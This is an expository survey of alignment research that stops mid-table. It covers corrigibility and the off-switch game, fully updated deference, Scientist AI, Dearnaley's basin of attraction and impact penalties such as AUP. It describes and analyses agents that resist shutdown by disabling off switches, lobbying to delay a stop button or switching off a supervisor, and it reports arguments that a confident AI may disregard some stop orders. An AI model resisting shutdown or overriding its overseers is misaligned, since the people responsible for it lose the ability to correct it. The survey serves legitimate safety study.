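The second agent is dangerous because it can succeed by changing people until they are easy to please. But fixing the target at people's earlier values can also go badly. People who have never heard of the pill may not have a view about it for the agent to protect, and a record of what they would have wanted without the agent won't contain one either. And few people today would want a machine to enforce the old view that landowners control everything above their fields. The agent could instead use a fixed description of how each person's values would respond to each possible set of circumstances. That target is formally uninfluenceable, but it brings back the heroin case unless the agent has some way to determine which responses to respect.

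People may also have preferences about how their values change. A patient might be willing to change her mind after talking to others who had taken the pill, but not because a drug had dulled her objections. Christiano, who warned that he might have misunderstood Russell, said Russell thinks an agent should learn how people want to deliberate about morals and then carry out that deliberation. This is more promising than choosing either the earlier or the later values, but it requires people to know what good deliberation is. Wei Dai, another participant in the thread, expected AI to speed up the activities people understand mathematically long before it sped up moral philosophy. If so, an agent that does science could change what people want faster than they can decide which changes to accept. Christiano agreed that AI might advance technology faster than philosophy, but thought researchers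 should treat this as a separate problem from controlling AI.

### Separating the answers from the actions

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose removing the incentive by building an AI that has no goals in the world. Their Scientist AI has two parts. One generates theories of cause and effect and weights them by how simple they are and how well they fit the data. The other uses those theories to estimate the probability of any answer to any question. The system keeps no memory from one question to the next. During training it changes only its own parameters, and it gets no reward for what happens in the world afterwards. Each properly posed question should have a single correct probability, so that the system can't choose an answer for the effects it would have.

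The Scientist AI would still take part in experiments. A program would propose them, favoring those expected to reduce uncertainty about the theories the most, and people would carry them out or simulate them. This expected reduction in uncertainty, called information gain, is different from the value of information. The temporary pill, with answers that are right 80 percent of the time, removes about 0.28 bits of uncertainty about what the patient wants. A permanent pill that always revealed the truth would remove a full bit, so it scores higher on information gain even though it would do lasting harm half the time. Bengio and colleagues would have the Scientist AI screen experiments and reject any that would count as harmful under some sufficiently plausible reading of the safety rules. People would still have to write those rules and decide which questions were worth answering.

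A system that only makes predictions can also affect what it predicts. For example, a forecast that residents will reject the dam could discourage its supporters from voting, and a forecast that they will approve it could do the opposite, so either forecast might come true. The proposed remedy is to ask what would happen if nobody saw the forecast. This is the same device as the envelope, but if the imagined situation contradicts what the system has learned, the probability is undefined and any answer fits.

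Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that much remains to be done. Researchers have used the underlying methods only on short theories in particular fields, and nobody has shown that they work at the scale of the largest AI systems. The search can also miss a good theory without any sign that it has done so. Giving the system every theory that human scientists have proposed would help, but not with hazards nobody has thought of yet.

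A user could also turn the system back into an agent. He could ask what an agent would do to get the dam built, carry out the answer, report what happened and ask again. An ordinary program could run the same loop without him, and developers would have a strong commercial reason to write one, since it would spare them carrying out each step by hand. Bengio and colleagues would have another copy of the Scientist AI refuse dangerous requests, but they say technical measures can't be enough and that laws and treaties are needed too.

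## Accepting correction, and whether early errors get corrected

An agent that asks good questions can still settle on a bad plan, and people may then order it to stop. Researchers call an agent corrigible if it doesn't resist when authorized people change its goals or switch it off. Most goals give an agent a reason to resist, because it can't achieve them once it is switched off. Russell's example is a robot told to fetch coffee. Value learning might remove that reason, since an agent that is unsure what people want can treat an order to stop as evidence about what they want.

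### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) reduces the problem to one decision by a robot. The robot's payoff is whatever its plan is worth to a human, and only she knows that value. The robot can bypass her and act at once, for example by disabling its off switch, or it can switch itself off. It can also propose the plan and wait for her to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

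Suppose the river agent has a plan that is worth +10 to the town with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the person at the switch never makes a mistake, she allows the plan only when it is good, so waiting for her decision is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average, and the agent has an incentive to keep its off switch.

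Now suppose she makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the plan is good or bad:

value of waiting = 0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 − 10e

This beats acting at once only if e is below 0.4. A more confident agent demands a more reliable human.

| Agent's confidence that the plan is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for a faultless human | The agent waits only if she errs less than |
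|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% of the time |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 10% of the time |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% of the time |

The agent defers only to someone who makes fewer mistakes than it expects to make itself. That is sometimes what we want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car knows what it is supposed to do and the toddler doesn't, so showing the child an off switch would be irresponsible.

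Their own model of human error is more optimistic than a fixed e, because it assumes people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Someone who is wrong 45 percent of the time about plans worth 1 or −1 would be wrong only 12 percent of the time about plans worth 10 or −10. This is reasonable for familiar decisions but doubtful for a new invention, where the stakes may be enormous and nobody has relevant experience.

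If the agent's belief about the plan's value is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting over the agent's best alternative is:

σ² × (how fast her chance of approving rises with the plan's value) − |μ| × (chance that she overrules the agent)

If she pressed the switch at random, the first part would be zero and the agent would only lose by waiting. Although the first part grows with the agent's uncertainty, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that an agent produces the most value when its uncertainty matches the evidence. They also show that the loss from making it more uncertain than that gets steeper as it has more options. An agent that does research will usually have many options.

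### Fully updated deference

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about AI alignment, calls the weak point of this approach the problem of fully updated deference. An agent that defers only to learn has no reason to defer once it has learned all it can. Suppose the river agent has read every survey and all the council minutes, and is 99 percent sure that the town would be better off with a dam. It expects the council to order a halt, and has already counted that objection as evidence. The order gives the agent no new information when it arrives, so the agent keeps building.

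The agent may disable its off switch before anyone orders it to shut down. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that in their game the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about what she wants. If the robot had other sources, it might disable its off switch, learn from them, and then decide whether to go ahead. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) also concludes that, when the human isn't perfectly rational, the robot keeps its off switch only if it is still uncertain.

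If the agent really is right 99 percent of the time, I think letting a less reliable council stop it makes the town worse off on average. One could then reply that there is no problem here, but that reply depends on the 99 percent being accurate.

The river agent that misread a badly worded ballot reached odds of about 4 × 10²⁵ to 1 in favor of the wrong conclusion. By the rule above, it would defer only to someone who makes fewer than one mistake in 4 × 10²⁵ decisions.

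### When the fault is in the learner

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, works through a case in which the learning system itself contains the error. (CIRL is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the framework behind the off-switch game.) An agent can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ. The human knows whether θ is 0 or 1, and the agent considers both equally likely, so the risky action is really worth either 2 or −50. But one time in ten, a programmer has made a sign error, and the agent believes the risky action is worth 2 + 52θ, which is 2 or 54.

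The faulty agent takes the risky action whatever the human recommends, because it rates the risky action above the safe one for either value of θ. In half of these cases the result is −50, which lowers the game's average value by 2.5. Since nobody can gain more than 2, the human loses on average however well she plays.

Adding an off switch doesn't help if the agent decides whether to obey it. The faulty agent would still rather carry on than stop, whatever a stop order leads it to believe about θ. If the designers hard-code obedience, the human can order the safe action and then a shutdown. She gets 1 from a working agent and 0 from a faulty one, or 0.9 on average. But if the agent can find a route on which the switch doesn't work, a faulty one takes it and the human loses again.

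Designers could reward the agent for accepting shutdown, but the right amount is hard to set. A large reward makes even a working agent shut itself down. Stuart Armstrong's proposal, utility indifference, gives the agent exactly the reward it would have expected from carrying on. Carey shows that in a simple version of this scheme, the agent will avoid the off switch for even a trivial gain, such as reusing the switch's parts for something else.

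Holtman (2020), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, simulates a similar problem in a car factory. The agent gets a reward of 2 for each petrol car, but this changes to −2 once people press a button to end petrol production. The reward for each electric car is 1 both before and after the press. The agent obeys the button, but before the press it diverts some production into lobbying people to delay it. If the reward for electric cars rises to 2 after the press, the lobbying stops, and if it rises to 2.5, the agent lobbies for an earlier press. Holtman proposes a safety layer that calculates the right compensation when people press the button. He proves that it works in a large set of non-hostile worlds, but warns that hostile ones may contain forces strong enough to break the agent's safety features. His simulated agent also predicts its world perfectly, which no value learner can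 do.

Other results suggest that the difficulty is general. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proves three theorems suggesting that agents that meet some innocent-looking conditions will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of their shutdown button, even when they must give up something they value to do so. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives a negative result for agents that simply maximize expected reward under their beliefs. In its setting, shutdown gives 0 reward forever, while states people consider catastrophic still give a little, so an agent can score higher by continuing through a catastrophe than by stopping.

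A learner could make a sign error without any bug, because behavior alone can't distinguish what a person wants from its opposite. Checking the agent's predictions isn't a complete safeguard. Under one proposal, the agent obeys every order for a trial period and then acts on its own only if its model predicted those orders well. Carey describes an agent that can't tell two actions apart, one good and one bad. It predicts the human's choices perfectly, passes the test, and then always performs the bad action. If the good action was shutting down, it will never shut down. He recommends a small, simple shutdown module that engineers can verify by itself and that works even if they have made large mistakes elsewhere. The agent must also have no reason to remove the module, and Carey leaves open how to arrange that.

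### Agents with reasons not to ask

Even without a programming error, an agent may prefer not to consult anyone. The off-switch game relies on a theorem that free information never makes a decision-maker worse off on average. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, points out that the theorem assumes an agent that maximizes expected utility and is certain that it will update by Bayes' rule. A real agent can't be certain of this, because exact updating takes too much computation. Agents that give extra weight to bad outcomes or work with ranges of probabilities also sometimes refuse free information.

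This is awkward because pessimism otherwise looks like the safer way to choose. Take the plan with a 60 percent chance of being good, where acting at once has an expected value of 2, and suppose the agent knows only that the human errs between 0 and 50 percent of the time. An agent that assumes a 25 percent error rate values waiting at 3.5, so it waits. A pessimistic agent assumes 50 percent and values waiting at 1, so it acts at once. If it is also pessimistic about the plan, it may switch itself off instead, so the effect of pessimism depends on what the agent is pessimistic about.

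Neth's other objection is that the agent may misunderstand the answer. His example is Rob, an AI assistant deciding whether to book Alice an expensive hotel. Rob thinks the booking is worth somewhere between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is worth 40, and asking her first is worth 40.5. If Rob mishears 2 percent of her answers, asking is worth about 39.7, so he books without asking. But if Rob is less sure that Alice would want the booking, and thinks its value lies between −40 and 60, booking is worth 10 and asking is worth 18. The same mishearing lowers the value of asking only to about 17.5, so Rob still asks. Neth's objections therefore matter most for confident agents, which are also the subject of the fully updated deference problem.

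Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, found that an AI may bypass even a perfectly rational human if each knows something the other doesn't. In their main example, a woman wants to delete some files. She knows whether her computer's operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and her AI assistant knows whether its code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

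| Her system | Value of running legacy code | Value of running modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always waits for permission, she should refuse on version 1.0, where the code would lose 1 on average, and agree on version 2.0, for an overall average payoff of 1. They do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern. She can then infer from its waiting that the code is modern, so she refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on 2.0. This raises the average to 1.75, which they cannot reach if the assistant always waits.

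Giving the human more information can make the assistant defer less. In one variant of the game, the assistant waits for her decision with both types of code when she knows only the first digit of her version number, but with only one type when she knows the full number. If the assistant can tell her everything it knows, there is an optimal strategy in which it always waits. When messages are limited, allowing one more can change the assistant from always waiting to hardly ever waiting.

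In these games the assistant isn't misbehaving when it bypasses the human, because it does so to benefit her by her own values. The results are still a problem for anyone who hopes to get an AI to defer to people by keeping them better informed. An agent that does science will often be in the assistant's position, because it will know far more about its inventions than it can explain to a council in an afternoon.

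### Who gives the order

Dearnaley doesn't see fully updated deference as an obstacle. In the comments under *Requirements for a Basin of Attraction to Alignment*, he argues that a well-aligned agent much more capable than people shouldn't shut down just because a small child told it to. He says an AI of roughly human ability might reasonably ignore a drunk yelling at it through an open microphone, and ask whether whoever gives the order is well informed and has a legitimate reason. He would make the shutdown switch hair-trigger for an AI that still can't be trusted not to kill everyone, and allow a more formal process for one that has behaved very well for a decade.

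Suppose an engineer orders a halt 90 percent of the time when a plan is bad and 10 percent of the time when it is good, while a drunk yells "stop" equally often in either case. By Bayes' rule, the engineer's order multiplies the odds that the plan is bad by 9, and the drunk's yelling leaves them unchanged. An agent that was 80 percent sure its plan was good drops to 31 percent after the engineer's order and stops. An agent that was 99 percent sure drops only to 92 percent and carries on.

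However, a mistaken agent would reason in the same way. If the river agent has wrongly concluded that residents want the valley flooded, an engineer who keeps trying to save the valley will seem to the agent like a poor judge of plans, and it will give her orders little weight. Dearnaley accepts that the agent must always allow that it may be malfunctioning. He suggests having several machines of similar ability but different design and training, each able to help shut down a faulty one. That should catch many faults, but not an error that all the machines learned from the same human writing.

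Designers could keep an agent from obeying drunks and toddlers, without having it judge each stop order on its merits, by deciding in advance whose orders count and giving those people a key. Suppose a good plan is worth 10, a bad one -10, and a stopped one 0. The agent is 99 percent sure its plan is good, and the people with the key err 5 percent of the time. If the agent's confidence is justified, waiting for their decision lowers the expected value from 9.8 to 9.4. If the agent is faulty and the plan is certainly bad, waiting saves 9.5 on average. The designers should therefore insist on deference whenever they see more than about a 4 percent chance of such a fault. A faulty agent might put that chance much lower, which is a good reason not to leave the decision to it.

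### The basin of attraction

Dearnaley's view would be safer if agents reliably became well aligned before they began to question orders. He expects that they could, because he thinks alignment has a basin of attraction, meaning a set of starting points from which a process ends up in the same place. He claims that an agent whose values start close enough to human values will bring them closer by itself. If that is true, designers don't have to get everything right on the first try.

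In the version that Dearnaley attributes to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, the agent is built as a value learner. Its goal is fixed, but its estimate of that goal improves as it learns. Dearnaley's 2024 version also covers other agents. He argues that any sufficiently capable agent that is nearly aligned will work out that it ought to be a value learner, or read about the idea and adopt it. *Requirements for a Basin of Attraction to Alignment* sets out the reasoning in 23 steps, written from the AI's point of view.

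One of the hardest steps, according to Dearnaley, concerns how an agent could approve a change to its own goals. If it evaluates the change using its current goals, it will always reject it, and if it uses the proposed goals, it will always approve it, so neither answer is informative. Dearnaley wants the agent to ask which set of goals is closer to what its makers would have chosen if they had been more capable, and to investigate that as a scientific question. But the rejection is uninformative only to an agent that already cares about what its makers would have chosen, and any other agent would be right to act on it.

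A toy model shows how such a basin could work and how it could fail. Let the agent's error be a number, with 0 meaning that it has people's values exactly right, and suppose each round of learning changes the error like this:

new error = ½ × old error + (old error)² + b

New evidence removes half the error. The squared term represents the tendency of an agent with wrong values to misjudge which evidence to trust, which worsens quickly as its error grows. The constant b represents a bias that evidence doesn't correct, such as a wrong model of human error.

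With b at 0, an agent that starts with an error of 0.4 goes to 0.36, then 0.31, then 0.25, and approaches 0. One that starts at 0.6 goes to 0.66, then 0.77, then 0.97, and keeps getting worse. The edge of the basin is at 0.5. With b at 0.05, even an agent that starts well keeps a permanent error of about 0.14, and the edge moves in to about 0.36, so the agent that started at 0.4 now gets worse too. With b at 0.07, there is no basin. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why starting close to human values isn't enough if the learning rule is unsound.

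### What has to go right

Dearnaley takes the learning rule seriously and wants the agent to start out knowing the basics of human bias and fatigue, because misunderstanding people's mistakes is one of the more plausible ways the whole project could fail.

Dearnaley is more relaxed about the first guess. He had written that missing the basin would take "a really bad screw-up", and a reader of *Alignment has a Basin of Attraction* asked whether most human projects might go that badly on the first try. He answered that an organization skilled enough to build such an AI, and actually trying to align it, should be able to get close enough. He is guessing at the width of the basin, which nobody has measured. In another discussion, he agreed that a first attempt at a value learner would almost certainly fail, and recommended starting inside a secure box, on easier problems and with other safeguards.

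The box matters because some mistakes can't be undone. If each revision of the agent's goals has a 1 percent chance of ending in disaster, the agent has about a 61 percent chance of getting through 50 revisions. Dearnaley recognizes that a single bad update could make a capable agent a threat to human survival. An update could also leave the agent harmless but stuck, if it no longer saw a need to improve its goals. Holtman warns of the same danger in agents that accept corrections through learning, especially when one correction can reduce their willingness to accept the next. He would add a separate emergency stop so that people could halt an agent that was moving away from human values.

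The most demanding condition is that the agent must care about what its designers meant, even where this differs from what they specified. Suppose the river agent's designers wanted it to serve the residents but accidentally defined "residents" as people who own property. The agent will learn more about what property owners want and correct its mistakes about them, but it will never correct the definition, because by its own standard the definition isn't a mistake. Complaints from tenants will give it no more reason to change course than complaints from people in another town.

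Dearnaley's argument that an AI ought to fulfill the purpose its makers intended is meant to close this gap. One reader objected that the argument shifts between two meanings of "purpose", the reason somebody made a thing and a goal that the thing itself pursues. An AI could recognize that its goals differ from what its makers intended and see no reason to change them. Dearnaley largely conceded the point, replying that the hard part is getting a language model to consistently play a character that acts as if its purpose is to do what people want. That is a sensible position, but it means designers have to build the motive into the model first, since the basin doesn't supply it.

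He argues that the motive needn't be perfect. He pictures a scale with complete devotion to the makers at one end and the self-interest of an evolved animal at the other. An AI near the selfish end might accept the whole argument and still refuse to change, while one near the devoted end would see its remaining selfishness as a flaw and want it removed. A balance point between them marks part of the basin's edge. He thinks this point lies well away from perfect devotion, because it would take a significant amount of selfishness to hold on to an obvious flaw. He also warns that language models pick up human self-interest from their training text, which could put them on the wrong side of that point.

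*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) describes a similar threshold in a toy world. The "child" is an agent that earns rewards of its own and a reward for serving its supervisor, the "mother", who can interrupt it. When the child can switch the mother off, it does so if the reward for serving her is less than about 0.82 times its own. So an agent can care somewhat about its supervisor and still switch her off. This is a reason to doubt that a little care will grow by itself, though it doesn't test Dearnaley's argument, because the child doesn't reason about its purpose.

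Dearnaley tried parts of the argument on GPT-4, which reproduced most of the points he asked about. He judged that it was close to the basin but perhaps not quite in it. Current models would surely do better. But this test measures whether a model understands the argument, and the reader's objection was that an AI could understand it perfectly and still not be motivated by it.

### More than one place to end up

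Informed and thoughtful people might settle on more than one set of values, though the picture of a basin suggests a single lowest point. Dearnaley considers a case with two similar end points. While the agent is far from both, it can get closer to both at once, just as a traveler ten miles from two neighboring villages can walk toward both for most of the way. Near the end, getting closer to one means moving away from the other. He thinks the choice between them may then take a lot of computation, or the two may turn out to be equally good.

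This is a fair answer for everyday matters, on which the end points would mostly agree. An agent that invents things may much sooner reach questions on which they disagree. People who want relief from distress and people who want feelings that fit what happened to them agree about therapy and head injuries, but disagree once the memory pill exists. Dearnaley notes that engineers sometimes realize they have taken a wrong turn and go back. But an agent that has adopted one set of values would use those values to judge whether it had taken a wrong turn, and patients who had taken the pill might no longer object to it.

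The off-switch game assumes that the human knows what the agent's plan is worth to her and that her order reveals it. This doesn't help when people haven't yet decided between two acceptable futures, because their order may not reveal any preference. An agent that treats orders only as evidence could find such an order uninformative and choose for them. For people to keep that choice, the agent has to treat their decision as binding even when it learns nothing from it.

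## Limiting impact

An order to stop comes too late if the agent has already done something that nobody can undo. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) gives the example of a factory robot that breaks expensive equipment because its designers left something out of its reward. Correcting the reward afterward doesn't repair the equipment. An impact penalty is meant to prevent such damage by lowering the agent's reward in proportion to how much it changes the world or people's options, so the designers don't have to list every change they would object to.

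Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, write the general form like this:

total reward = task reward − λ × distance(current state, baseline state)

The baseline is the state that designers compare the world with, and the distance measures how far the world has moved from it. The weight λ determines how much the agent has to gain for a given change to be worthwhile. A flat ban on irreversible changes would be simpler but would rule out too many tasks. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) contrasts an agent that breaks a vase to take a shortcut with one that breaks eggs to make an omelette. A moderate penalty outweighs the little time the shortcut saves, but not the larger reward for the omelette.

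### Compared with what?

The obvious baseline is the world as it was when the agent started, but this gives the agent a reason to prevent changes that would happen without it. Krakovna and colleagues tested this in a toy simulation of a restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer while the agent walks to a goal nearby. An eaten dish is an irreversible change from the starting state, so agents with two of the three penalties they tried took the sushi off the belt. An agent with no penalty usually left it alone.

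Designers can instead use an inaction baseline, which is the state the world would now be in if the agent had never done anything. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent is not penalized for letting him. But this baseline gives the agent a reason to undo its own work, which researchers call offsetting. In another test, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so the agent is penalized for as long as the vase stays intact. Its best plan is to take the vase off the belt, collect the reward and put the vase back. Similarly, an agent that had cured a patient of a fatal disease could reduce its penalty by letting her die afterwards.

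Turner and colleagues solve this with a *stepwise* inaction baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that one step. The agent is penalized only once for moving the vase, when it earns the reward, so it gains nothing by putting the vase back. But comparing only the immediate results would miss delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, little changes at that step, and by the time the vase breaks, the baseline already includes the vase being on the belt. The agent therefore has to simulate what would happen later if it did nothing further, both with and without the action, and compare the two futures.

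The stepwise baseline also removes the incentive for offsetting that people would want. Lindner and colleagues discuss an agent that has to open the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door, and closing the door behind it doesn't reduce the penalty. They suggest that an agent should be free to undo side effects of the steps toward its goal, but not the consequences of reaching the goal. The agent would need a causal model to tell these apart, and many tasks have no single moment at which the agent reaches its goal.

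Another suggestion is to keep rewarding the agent as long as the task stays done, so that it won't undo its work. Lindner and colleagues object that a reward large enough to work might also lead the agent to ignore harmful side effects, and would give it a reason to resist shutdown.

Doing nothing isn't always safe either. If an agent is driving a car on a winding road, doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash. Krakovna and colleagues point out that such an agent would get no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the coffee would have spilled in the crash too. An agent that already ran a river town's floodgates would have a similar problem, since the town would flood if it did nothing, and that flood would be the baseline. Someone has to design a safe default for it, which requires knowing what people would consider safe.

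### Measuring the change

The simplest measure of distance is how hard it would be to return to the baseline. But once the agent has broken one vase, it can't return to the baseline and the penalty is already at its maximum, so breaking a hundred more doesn't increase it.

*Relative reachability*, which Krakovna and colleagues propose, counts how many possible states the agent has put out of reach. They define R(x; y) as how easily the agent can get from state x to state y. It is 1 if the agent is already at y and 0 if it can never get there. In between, it shrinks with the number of steps, so with a discount of 0.99 per step, a state ten steps away counts as about 0.90. The distance is the average loss over all N states:

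distance = (1/N) × Σₛ max( R(baseline; s) − R(current; s), 0 )

Suppose there are 100 states and the agent has to move a box out of its way. If pushing the box into a corner makes 40 states permanently unreachable and pushing it aside makes 5 unreachable, the relative reachability penalties are 0.40 and 0.05, ignoring travel time. In Krakovna and colleagues' version of this test, agents with the simple measure always pushed the box into the corner, while agents with relative reachability took a slightly longer route and pushed it aside. Relative reachability worked well with the stepwise baseline across their sushi, vase and box tests.

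These results probably overstate how well the method works. For each penalty, the researchers tried eight weights and kept the one that scored best on the designers' true preferences, which the agent could not see. Real designers couldn't choose a weight this way, because they use a penalty when they can't write those preferences down. Relative reachability also requires comparing every pair of states, which is impractical for anything much larger than a small grid.

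Turner and colleagues' *attainable utility preservation* (AUP) requires less computation. The designers give the agent a set of auxiliary goals, which it doesn't pursue but must remain about as able to pursue as before. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the total discounted reward the agent could earn under auxiliary goal i if it took action a in state s and then did as well as possible by that goal. Then:

penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ | Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing) |

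AUP reward = task reward − λ × penalty(s, a) / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, nothing)

The division keeps the penalty from depending on the units of the auxiliary rewards. The set doesn't have to include the correct goal, because an agent that stays able to pursue many arbitrary goals will probably stay able to pursue the right one. Spilled paint, for example, gets in the way of every goal that needs a clean floor. Turner and colleagues generated the auxiliary goals at random, and five were enough to prevent the side effect in a test like the one with the box.

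AUP also counts increases in ability as impact, because an agent about to be shut down could greatly increase its ability to pursue almost any goal by disabling its off switch. A penalty that counted only losses wouldn't discourage this.

Turner and colleagues compared several designs on five small grids. They checked whether the agent irreversibly pushed a crate into a corner, bumped into a person, disabled its off switch, put a rescued vase back on a belt, or stopped a pallet on its way to somebody. "Yes" in the table means the agent behaved as well as it could.

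| Design | Crate | Person | Off switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| AUP | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| AUP, inaction baseline | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| AUP, losses only | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Relative reachability, inaction baseline | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |

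Relative reachability did worse here mostly because of its baseline and because it counted only losses. Turner and colleagues expected it to pass all five tests if it used AUP's baseline and, like AUP, counted gains as well as losses.

A version of AUP that learned without simulating the future failed the off-switch test. The agent had two steps in which to disable the switch, so if it did nothing at the first step, it could still disable the switch at the second. Disabling the switch immediately therefore adds only one step of activity compared with waiting. If the auxiliary goal is simply to stay on, the penalty is 1. With the experiment's discount factor of 0.996, the penalty would be 250 if the comparison were with being off.

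### Two ways to stop a flood

Suppose the river agent has to protect the town from floods. Plan A is to dig a new channel around the town, and plan B is to raise the existing banks. The designers have chosen three auxiliary goals. The numbers are invented. To keep the arithmetic simple, the penalty is the average change, without AUP's division.

| | Plan A: new channel | Plan B: higher banks |
|---|---|---|
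| Task reward | 10 | 8 |
| Change in ability to generate power | 0 | 0 |
| Change in ability to irrigate farms | +8 | −1 |
| Change in ability to keep fish stocks up | −4 | −1 |
| Average size of change | 4 | 0.67 |

Plan A scores 10 − 4λ and plan B scores 8 − 0.67λ, so the agent chooses plan B and raises the banks once λ exceeds 0.6. Two thirds of plan A's penalty comes from improving irrigation, which the farmers might welcome. If only losses counted, plan A's average would fall from 4 to 1.33, and the agent would prefer plan A until λ reached 3.

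The weight can also be too high. Doing nothing scores 0, which beats both plans when the weight is above 12. Designers often start with a high weight and lower it until the agent does something useful, but Lindner and colleagues warn that the range of good weights may be very narrow. Suppose raising the banks changed the auxiliary goals by 3 on average instead of 0.67. The agent would then choose plan B only for weights between 2 and about 2.67. A designer who tried 6, then 3, then 1.5 would see the agent do nothing at the first two weights and dig the channel at the third.

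*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes adjusting the weight while the agent runs, and offers statistical guarantees on the long-run rate of bad outcomes. That could work well when an agent makes thousands of similar decisions and no single mistake is serious. But even a low rate allows some bad outcomes, and with a new channel the first one might be permanent.

### Harmless and harmful changes

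A penalty on the size of a change applies equally to good and bad changes. Lindner and colleagues imagine an agent that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for the mass of waste it releases. Suppose two reactions yield the same amount of product, but one releases ten tons of oxygen a day and the other two tons of poison. The agent will choose the poisonous reaction at any penalty weight low enough for it to run the plant at all. It also has no reason to remove carbon dioxide from the air, even if it finds a way to do so at no cost.

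Designers could count poison more heavily than oxygen, but then they would be specifying values again, which the penalty was supposed to make easier. Even a random set of auxiliary goals depends on how the designers describe the world. In a grid with one crate and one person, nearly every random goal involves something that matters, but random goals about the positions of air molecules would not protect fish.

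The problem gets worse as the agent gets better at prediction. The weather is so sensitive that moving a truck today might change where it rains next month. An agent that could trace these effects would find that everything it does has an enormous impact, so it might do nothing. If the designers then lowered the weight on the impact penalty until the agent acted, the penalty might be too small to stop it from causing a real disaster. The designers could have the agent track only coarse features of the world, but a capable agent might do better with finer ones. Lindner and colleagues point to an unimplemented idea of Armstrong and Levinstein's, which is to compare the *probabilities* of outcomes with and without the action. As far as anyone can tell, moving the truck makes rain on a given day neither more nor less likely, so the penalty would be almost zero.

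An impact penalty helps limit accidental effects, but an agent that does science is supposed to have large intended ones. A cure for malaria would change how well the agent could achieve many auxiliary goals, and the penalty would grow with the number of people saved. A large enough task reward could outweigh the penalty, but designers can't safely give an agent such a reward unless they already trust it to value the right things.

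### Reading preferences from the state of the world

If a penalty works because the world is already arranged roughly as people like it, the agent could learn their preferences directly from that arrangement. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) considers a robot that must cross a room with a vase in the middle. Its user, Alice, forgot to mention the vase. But she has been walking around the room for some time and the vase is still intact, so she has probably been avoiding it.

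Suppose Alice has crossed the room ten times and the vase is still intact. If she doesn't care about the vase, she has a 20 percent chance of breaking it each time, and if she does care, the chance is 1 percent. The vase would survive ten crossings with a probability of 0.11 in the first case and 0.90 in the second, so a robot that started at even odds would now be 89 percent sure that she cares. Shah and colleagues' algorithm makes the same kind of inference over many possible reward functions. For each one, it adds up the probabilities of all the histories that could have led to the present state, then searches for the reward function that explains that state best.

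They compared the algorithm with relative reachability and a simpler penalty. In one test, a toy train runs on batteries, and the robot's instructions mention only a purple door. Both penalties treat putting a battery in the train as a side effect, so the robot lets the train stop. The algorithm infers from a missing battery and the still-running train that Alice wants the train to run, so the robot replaces the battery. In another room, the vase stands far from anywhere Alice has reason to walk. The algorithm finds no evidence that she cares about the vase, and the robot breaks it, whereas both penalties protect it.

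Oddly, giving the robot less information fixed this. When it didn't know where Alice had started, it had to consider routes that would have taken her past the vase, and it then avoided breaking the vase. The result also depends on how long the robot assumes she has been acting. If it assumes she took 100 steps to pick two apples, it infers that she can't care much about apples.

Lindner, Shah and colleagues extended the method beyond small grids in *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (2021). They used neural networks to simulate actions backward in time, and reproduced particular skills of simulated robots from a single state. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) describes such a state as a kind of choice that people have already made. For example, if a carpet on a possible route is pristine, people must have chosen to walk around it.

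For an agent that does research, the most important limitation is that people value many things they did nothing to bring about. Shah and colleagues give the example of oxygen. People want the air to contain it, but they didn't put it there, so the algorithm wouldn't infer that they care. Shah and colleagues consider this a minor problem for household robots but think it might become important for more capable systems. Much of what a new technology could damage is like this, including the climate and the fish in the river. A penalty would protect these things without evidence that anyone wants them, as it protected the distant vase.

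### Caution that comes from learning

In *Requirements for a STEM-capable AGI Value Learner*, Dearnaley holds that a value learner with scientific ability would limit its own impact without a separate penalty. He describes value learners as aiming for outcomes they are *confident* people will prefer. A large change tends to take the agent outside the range where its models are valid, so a pessimistic agent favors smaller changes until it has learned more.

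The river agent's two plans show how this differs from a fixed penalty. Suppose the agent now has three hypotheses about what the residents value. Under the first two, they mainly want protection from floods, and under the third, they are deeply attached to the river running through the town.

| | First hypothesis | Second hypothesis | Third hypothesis | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A: new channel | 14 | 12 | −20 | −20 |
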